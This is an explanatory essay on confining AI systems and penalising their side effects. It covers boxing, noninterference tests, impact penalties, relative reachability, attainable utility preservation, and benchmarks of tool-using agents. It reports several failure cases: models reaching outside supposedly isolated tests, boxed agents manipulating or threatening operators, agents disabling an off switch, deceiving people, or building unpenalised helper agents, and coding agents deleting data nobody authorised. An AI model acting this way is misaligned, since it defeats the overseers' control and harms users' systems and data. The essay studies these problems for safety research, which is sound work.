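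The proof does not cover the period before the agent has learned enough, and the arguments given for that period are only informal. The algorithm is also far too demanding for any real computer to run. Even so, the proposal shows that a sealed room and a suitable goal can support each other.

Cohen and colleagues define "benign" using the phrase "causally descended", but their proposal does not settle what counts as influence. They also set aside the metaphysical question of what the state of the real world is. If the tiniest physical influence counted, even the true rewards would seem to fail the test, because the disturbed air outside pulls very slightly on the operator's brain. The proposal therefore needs a coarser notion of influence, such as one that counts only effects the agent could predict.

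### A useful answer is a large influence

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI system buried under a dozen metres of concrete, which nobody may approach, would be "safe, but useless". Its builders want it to cure cancer or invent new technology, which gives it a large influence on the world. If the system may talk only to a woman called Alice, and she carries out plans that she doesn't fully understand, she has become its arms and legs. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes boxing a superintelligent system hopeless, even if it never tricks Alice into letting it out.

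One reply is that the box can still limit influence to what Alice reads and does. Confinement in Rushby's sense restricts the route influence takes. If it works, people trying to prevent harm can concentrate on one line of text instead of every wire and wall. They can also limit how much the agent can say. If the agent may answer only "yes" or "no" at a fixed time, it can choose between at most two courses of events. If it may write a page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, it can choose among up to $2^{16{,}000}$.

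Limiting the number of possible answers limits how precisely an agent can steer the world, but not how much difference its choice makes, since even a single "yes" could start a war. Designers can confine the agent further by restricting which answers are acceptable. If the box's task is to factor a number, the engineer can require the prime factors in increasing order and check them herself. Only one answer will pass, so if the box releases it at a fixed time, the agent can only choose whether to give it.

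Arbital gives a similar example of a boxed system that reports only that it has reliably proved certain theorems, which people specified in advance. This could plausibly be safe, but nobody knows how to use such reports to make a decisive difference to the world. According to Arbital, the central difficulty of boxing is that the channel must carry information that matters, but the agent must not be able to use it to manipulate the people who read it.

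Cohen and colleagues try to remove the agent's reason for misusing the answer. They concede that their agent would aim for a convincing answer, not necessarily a correct one, and suggest that operators could ask it in a later episode for the best argument against an earlier proposal. The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator rewards it. They think such threats would not be very credible, because the operator could prevent the damage by doing nothing once he leaves. That may be true of a threat he recognises, but it doesn't help if he mistakes a harmful plan for a good one.

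The objection is right that a sealed box does not make every answer safe. The claim that any useful channel gives up all safety is less convincing, because factoring can be useful and the engineer can check the result. But the builders most want answers such as a design for a new medicine, which are much harder to check.

### The boundary that people built

In August 2026, OpenAI's "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" and a separate investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that models in supposedly isolated tests had reached outside systems.

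In these failures, deleting the models' commands from the record changes what happened on the outside systems, so the tests violated noninterference. Definitions based on interventions or on possible histories give the same result, even if we ignore the pull of an electron or the effects of a butterfly. The failures happened because the boundary people built did not isolate the models as they had supposed.

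A definition of confinement is flawed if a system can meet it fully and still leak in a way that matters. For example, a kernel could satisfy noninterference in a model that omits timing, yet leak information through timing. Adding timing to the model would address that flaw. Fixing the 2026 failures instead means making the real boundary match the intended one.

Testers can also test for noninterference by running the same test many times with the model and many times with a program that does nothing, then comparing what the outside systems record. A consistent difference reveals a leak. Finding no difference is weaker evidence of confinement, because noninterference covers every possible sequence of commands and the testers will have tried only a few.

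## Using influence to penalise an AI system's side effects

Many useful agents, such as a robot that carries parts across a factory or a program that answers someone's email, cannot be sealed off because their tasks require them to change things outside themselves. Some researchers have proposed penalising such agents for their influence, so that an agent earns a reward for its task and loses some of it for whatever else it changes.

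*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) shows why the reward alone is not enough. A powerful AI system could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or cure a woman's cancer by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. Designers could forbid such things one by one, but the list would have to grow with the system's abilities, and anything they forgot would remain allowed. A general penalty for changing things might cover what they forgot, and people might find it easier to agree on. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) points out that people who disagree about whether an invasion was good can still agree that it changed a great deal.

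Any penalty for side effects needs a baseline, a measure of how far the world has moved from it, and a model that predicts both the result of the agent's action and the baseline itself.

### Comparing on with off

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's goal as

$$U = u - \mu R.$$

Here $u$ is the reward for the task, $R$ is the penalty for impact, and $\mu$ sets how much the penalty counts. The reward has an upper limit, so the agent cannot justify an enormous impact by repeating the task many times.

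Their baseline is a world in which nobody succeeded in switching the AI on. To give that world a probability, they send the "on" signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through. The AI has a low impact if the world given $X$ is much like the world given $\neg X$.

Atom by atom, the two worlds are never alike, so Armstrong and Levinstein compare coarse descriptions. They suggest millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, one possible penalty is

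$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|.$$

Because this compares probabilities, unpredictable effects on the weather mostly cancel, as Armstrong had intended in 2012.

Taking the maximum is a weak test when the list is long. Suppose it has 100 entries, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 if the AI stays off, and the AI would fix 50 of them at 1. Any complete list then has a probability of $2^{-100}$ without the AI and at most $2^{-50}$ with it, so $R$ is only about $9 \times 10^{-16}$. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of their formula could also work. The trace distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, would catch this case because it is almost 1.

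Another of their measures uses detectability. A nineteenth-century Londoner had a low impact if nobody today could tell whether he existed. For an AI, the measure is how much of the world an ideal reasoner would have to examine, 50 years later, before the evidence favoured one answer by ten to one on whether the AI had been turned on. A smaller share means a larger impact. This distinguishes degrees of impact even if a complete record of the world would always reveal the AI.

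#### Conditioning is not supposing

Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity. They note that someone interested in what $X$ causes, rather than what it is evidence for, may prefer a counterfactual supposition.

The difference can matter a great deal. Suppose that thunderstorms come on one day in 100 and cut the power half the time, and that nothing else cuts it. The gas blocks the signal with probability 0.01 in a storm and 0.0001 otherwise. A blocked signal is then strong evidence of a storm:

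$$P(\text{storm} \mid \neg X) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.01}{0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.50.$$

The probability of a power cut is therefore about 0.25 given $\neg X$ and 0.005 given $X$. If power cuts are the only variable, an AI that does nothing receives a penalty of about 0.25. It could reduce the penalty to zero by cutting the power itself on a quarter of days. With Pearl's $do$ operator, the probability is 0.005 either way and this incentive disappears. Designers can also avoid the problem by making the noise in the gas independent of everything else, as Woodward's fourth condition requires.

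### Getting some work out of it

An agent with a very large $\mu$ does nothing. Designers could lower $\mu$ step by step until the agent starts to be useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single step might take it from doing nothing to being dangerous. There may be no safe value of $\mu$, because news that an AI had done something could by itself affect economic policy and later AI research.

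Designers could exempt the AI's message $O$ from the penalty by comparing only worlds in which that same message came out of the machine, with a random generator producing it if the AI is off. The penalty would then limit every effect except those of the message, which would remain as dangerous as the answer from a boxed system.

The penalty could also exempt a particular outcome. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random generator picks one if the AI is off. A year later, the owners announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. The generator's pick does so one time in 1,000. If the penalty compares only worlds where the owners announce that the stock won, the AI can make a win likely without being penalised for the win itself. It is still penalised for anything that would not normally accompany a lucky pick.

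In one example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser needs two coordinates to hit it. One AI, Alice, computes the first coordinate and measures her impact assuming that the other AI, Bob, is off. The laser would then miss, so her output would change little. Bob computes the second coordinate assuming that Alice is off. Together they deflect the asteroid, though each has a low impact by its own calculation. The scheme fails if either AI can tell that the other is running.

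The same kind of gap is a danger in *low impact*. Two AI systems share a task, and if either does nothing, the other will do all of it. Each compares the result of its work with the result of doing nothing, finds them nearly the same, and concludes that it has almost no impact. Together, they can then change the world as much as the task allows. An agent might even build its own backup to make its impact seem small. Lewis's theory had the same problem with the backup radio transmitter.

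### Doing nothing is also an action

*low impact* considers a penalty proportional to the expected distance between the outcome of a policy $\pi$ and the outcome of a privileged policy $\pi_0$, which is to do nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert (o \mid \pi_0) - (o \mid \pi) \rVert\,\big].$$

Even a machine that does nothing has physical effects, and any other action leads to different weather. The agent therefore incurs nearly the full penalty for disturbing the weather by acting at all, and it can then steer the weather without any further penalty.

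Suppose a storm will hit exactly one of 1,000 equally likely towns next year. There is a 0.999 probability that it hits a different town than it would have under $\pi_0$, whether the agent does something harmless or aims the storm at a particular town. A penalty on differences between outcomes is therefore equally likely to apply to both actions, but a penalty on differences between probabilities is higher for aiming, because only aiming raises one town's risk from 0.001 to 1.

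The essay also raises a concern about this remedy, which might permit an agent to release poison as long as nobody can predict who will be hurt. If the poison kills one of 1,000 residents at random, each resident's risk of death rises by only 0.001. But the number of deaths is certain to rise by one, so the penalty is large if the designers included that number among their variables.

An agent could also go to extremes to reduce the penalty. To keep everything as it would have been under $\pi_0$, it might spread across galaxies to hold matter on its expected course, or alter its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing. After curing cancer, it might kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged.

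Testing may not reveal these problems. During training, an agent may have a simple model in which its actions affect only a few things, so a penalty that counts affected variables works. The penalty stops working only when the agent learns enough physics to see that every action affects everything in its future light cone.

### A vase on a conveyor belt

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests several baselines in *gridworlds*, small simulated rooms made of squares. In one, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and should then leave it alone for the rest of the 20 steps.

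To compare the baselines with invented numbers, suppose the vase breaks at step 5 if nobody touches it. The agent takes it off at step 1, and if the agent puts it back, the vase breaks at step 7. With the starting state or inaction as the baseline, the agent loses a point for every step on which the vase's condition, intact or broken, differs from the baseline. With stepwise inaction, it loses a point for each action that changes whether the vase will eventually break.

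| Baseline | Compared with | Points if the vase stays off | Points if the agent puts it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The room at the beginning | 50 | 36 |
| Inaction | The room if the agent had never acted | 34 | 48 |
| Stepwise inaction | The room if the agent had skipped its latest action | 49 | 48 |

With the inaction baseline, the agent saves the vase, collects its reward and then destroys the vase, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. In their experiments, several penalties with this baseline produced that behaviour, although an agent with no penalty performed almost perfectly.

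The starting state works well as a baseline here only because the agent's task is to preserve it. In another gridworld, the belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent only has to cross the room. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalised for departures from the starting state takes the dish away. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*, and found it with two of the three measures they tried. With either inaction baseline, the customer also eats the sushi in the state used for comparison, so the agent leaves the dish alone.

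Stepwise inaction avoids both faults. It keeps the past as it was and changes only the latest act, like Lewis's rule with a direction of time added. But a simple version misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. To catch such effects, Krakovna and colleagues compare two futures, one in which the agent takes its latest action and one in which it doesn't. In both, the agent does nothing afterwards.

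They also describe a case that this does not solve, in which an agent is driving on a winding road and doing nothing means a crash. The agent is then not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but an equivalent is hard to define for tasks in general. Another default is to hand control to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy that takes as its reference an agent that always delegates to a human, though it does so to judge performance, not side effects.

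Offsetting is sometimes desirable. Naiff and Goel mention a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and should close it afterwards. They suggest comparing over short periods, within which the agent has a reason to undo temporary changes. Reversing a change made long ago can do serious harm, because people may have made plans that depend on the change.

### Options that remain open

A baseline still needs a measure of distance. One candidate is whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, but an agent that has broken one vase can't get back any more than an agent that has broken a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability* instead. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$, and let $\gamma$ be a discount between 0 and 1. The reachability of $y$ from $x$, and the distance of the current state $s_t$ from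 the baseline $s'_t$, are

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

The second formula averages, over all states, how much harder each has become to reach.

A third gridworld has a box in the agent's way. Pushing it into a corner is quickest, but nobody can get it out again. Pushing it sideways takes slightly longer and leaves it movable. Neither push can be exactly undone, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. In the experiments, agents penalised only for being unable to return to the baseline pushed the box into the corner, while agents penalised using relative reachability pushed it sideways.

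The penalty still levels off quickly as the agent does more damage. Suppose a room has 100 vases, each intact or broken, and ignore discounting. Breaking one vase puts half of all combinations out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking $k$ vases gives a penalty of $1 - 2^{-k}$, which is about 0.999 for ten. The penalty therefore gives an agent that has broken ten vases almost no reason to spare the other ninety. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value. This could help, but it would bring back the need to specify what people value.

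In a gridworld with an off switch, agents with the inaction baseline disabled the switch to finish their task when the penalty counted only losses in what they could reach. Counting gains as well prevented this. The calculations required a perfect simulator and the reachability of every state from every other, which is feasible only in tiny worlds.

### What the agent could still achieve

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral dissertation, presents it as a way to limit the damage when designers have specified the wrong goal. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most that the agent can expect to achieve for an auxiliary goal $i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursues only that goal. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, one version of the agent's reward is

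$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals, a clean floor and a stock of assembled parts. If it does nothing now, it could still achieve 10 points for the floor and 6 for the parts. A short route would knock over a tin of paint and reduce these to 4 and 5, so the penalty is $7/16$, or about 0.44. A longer route would leave them at 10 and 5.5, for a penalty of about 0.03. With $\lambda = 1$ and rewards of 1.0 for the short route and 0.9 for the long one, the short route scores 0.56 and the long one 0.87, so the robot takes the long route.

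Turner hopes that an agent which keeps its ability to pursue many goals will also keep its ability to pursue the correct one, so that designers can fix their mistake later. He found that the method produced cautious and effective behaviour in gridworlds, even with randomly generated auxiliary goals, and that it also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life. Because the formula counts gains as well as losses, it should discourage an agent from acquiring power.

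The choice between sorting and factoring in the steel box has almost no impact by this measure. It moves every air molecule in the room, but the program can achieve about as much afterwards either way. Unpredictable storms don't add to the penalty either, because $Q_i$ is an average over possible outcomes. If the program could aim a storm, its ability to achieve some goals would change, and the penalty would rise.

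#### Does physics measure impact?

Turner defends the idea behind this in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), which he posted under his online name. He argues that impact is change in our ability to get what we want. An event must make some physical difference to matter to us, but most physical differences don't matter. Losing one's keys or failing an important exam changes few objects but greatly changes what one can do.

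Naiff and Goel give an example from Armstrong in which an AI calculates that its actions will slightly shift the Earth and, over a billion years, the orbits of the planets. If impact were measured by the amount of matter displaced, killing everyone on Earth would count as trivial by comparison.

However, Turner's account of impact is about people's abilities, while the AUP formula measures the agent's. If the factory robot locks the engineer in her office, it can still clean the floor and assemble parts as well as before. It gets no penalty unless one of its auxiliary goals depends on her being free. Random auxiliary goals may often overlap with hers, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

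Measuring people's abilities directly raises a different difficulty. The commenter johnswentworth pointed out that what people want depends on their model of the world, which may contain things that do not exist. An AI could therefore preserve what they expect to attain by deceiving them. TurnTrout added the example of a driver about to notice that he is heading for a cliff. Distracting him would keep his expectations high. TurnTrout conceded that the formulas are not yet good enough to serve as an AI's explicit objective, but maintained that AUP could stop an agent from catastrophically reducing people's power.

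An agent can also avoid a penalty for gaining power by shifting its abilities to something else. Naiff and Goel report Armstrong's argument that the agent can build a second agent that it does not control, whose abilities don't count towards the first agent's penalty. Persuading a human to act for the first agent could have the same result.

### Where the definition of influence went

AUP does not define influence, because its formula already relies on the concept. The difference between $Q_i(s,a)$ and $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is the effect of intervening on the agent's action while holding the present state fixed. Somebody has to choose $\varnothing$, and the model has to predict what would follow from actions that the agent may never take.

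An agent whose model treats correlation as influence will calculate the wrong penalty. In the earlier example of the chip and the email, the email says "sorting" with probability 0.74 when the chip sorts and 0.26 when it factors. Suppose that factoring is the default and that one auxiliary goal is for the email to say "sorting". An agent that has learned only the correlation will calculate that sorting changes its prospects for this goal by 0.48, when the correct figure is 0.

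Where we draw the agent's boundary matters in the same way. If two copies of an agent each measure their own impact while holding the other's action fixed, they are using the larger of the two prisoner's dilemma tables and can miss their joint effect. Treating them as one agent would count that effect, but the formula doesn't determine which treatment is right.

Naiff and Goel add that the agent calculates its penalty with its own model of the world, so it can lower the penalty by changing the model until it predicts a small impact. They also worry that the agent's concept of impact could diverge from ours as it learns more physics. They found little research on either problem and conclude that a useful concept of low impact has to derive from human values. If so, the approach loses some of the simplicity that made it attractive, though it might still be easier to specify what counts as a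 big change than everything people value.

Moving the problem in this way is useful because an engineer can inspect a default action, a list of goals and a predictive model, and argue about each. The penalty also differs from one action to another, so it does not fail merely because every electron pulls on everything else. Its reliability depends on the choice of default action, goals and model, not on any fact about which things the agent "really" affects.

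### Side effects of agents with tools

Later research has reduced AUP's dependence on such calculations. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, name three limitations of the original method: it requires calculating the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and it gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. They keep the comparison with a cautious default action, but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from separate overseers and adjust $\lambda$ as harms occur.

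Several recent tests of language-model agents use a different standard, which is whether the user authorised a change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the designers list the permitted changes $A$. If $W$ is the set of changes the agent makes, its side effects are simply

$$W \setminus A,$$

the changes that are not on the list. An agent that should cancel one meeting and also cancels the whole series has a side effect, even though the requested meeting is gone.

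Of 2,211 runs with 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 15.2 per cent had such a side effect, as did 12.8 per cent of the runs that counted as successful. The second figure includes runs on ambiguous tasks, such as a request to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two. The agent should ask which one, but these runs count as successful automatically because no particular outcome is required. Among successful runs on unambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1 per cent, which is still high for a program that works through an inbox every day.

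Programming agents can also cause side effects that their users did not ask for. In one test from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a folder to be tidied, and some agents delete the only copy of the passwords for a live system along with the rubbish. Claude Code never overstepped when the instructions stated what it was allowed to touch, but it did so in 17.1 per cent of the matching cases without that statement. This suggests that the agent could respect a boundary it was given but often failed to infer one. *SNARE* (2026), which generates test cases for the same behaviour, found it in 19.5 per cent of harmless tasks. These rates depend heavily on how the testers choose their cases, so they do not show how often users meet the problem. Qu and colleagues also cite a case outside testing, in which a Replit agent destroyed more than 1,200 records in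 2025.

A list of permissions avoids some of the trouble with baselines. Deleting a file that another program would have deleted a minute later has no lasting impact compared with doing nothing, but it is still a violation if nobody authorised it. If two agents back each other up, neither can excuse a change on the grounds that the other would have made it, because each is responsible for its own changes.

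The list doesn't remove the need for a model of the world. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), which traces the study of side effects back to relative reachability, cites a finding that leading agents repeated a change in 56 to 74 per cent of episodes where the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice. An agent that doesn't know whether its first payment went through may pay again, and both payments can look authorised.

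Testers must also find changes nobody anticipated. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends separately searching the record of an agent's actions, since a marking scheme cannot list every unwanted purchase or subscription in advance. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) argues that a proper measurement must also check the final state for changes the task did not call for. These checks cover the files, messages and accounts that testers record, so they would miss a change in what people do after reading an authorised message, even if it were far larger than any change in the log.
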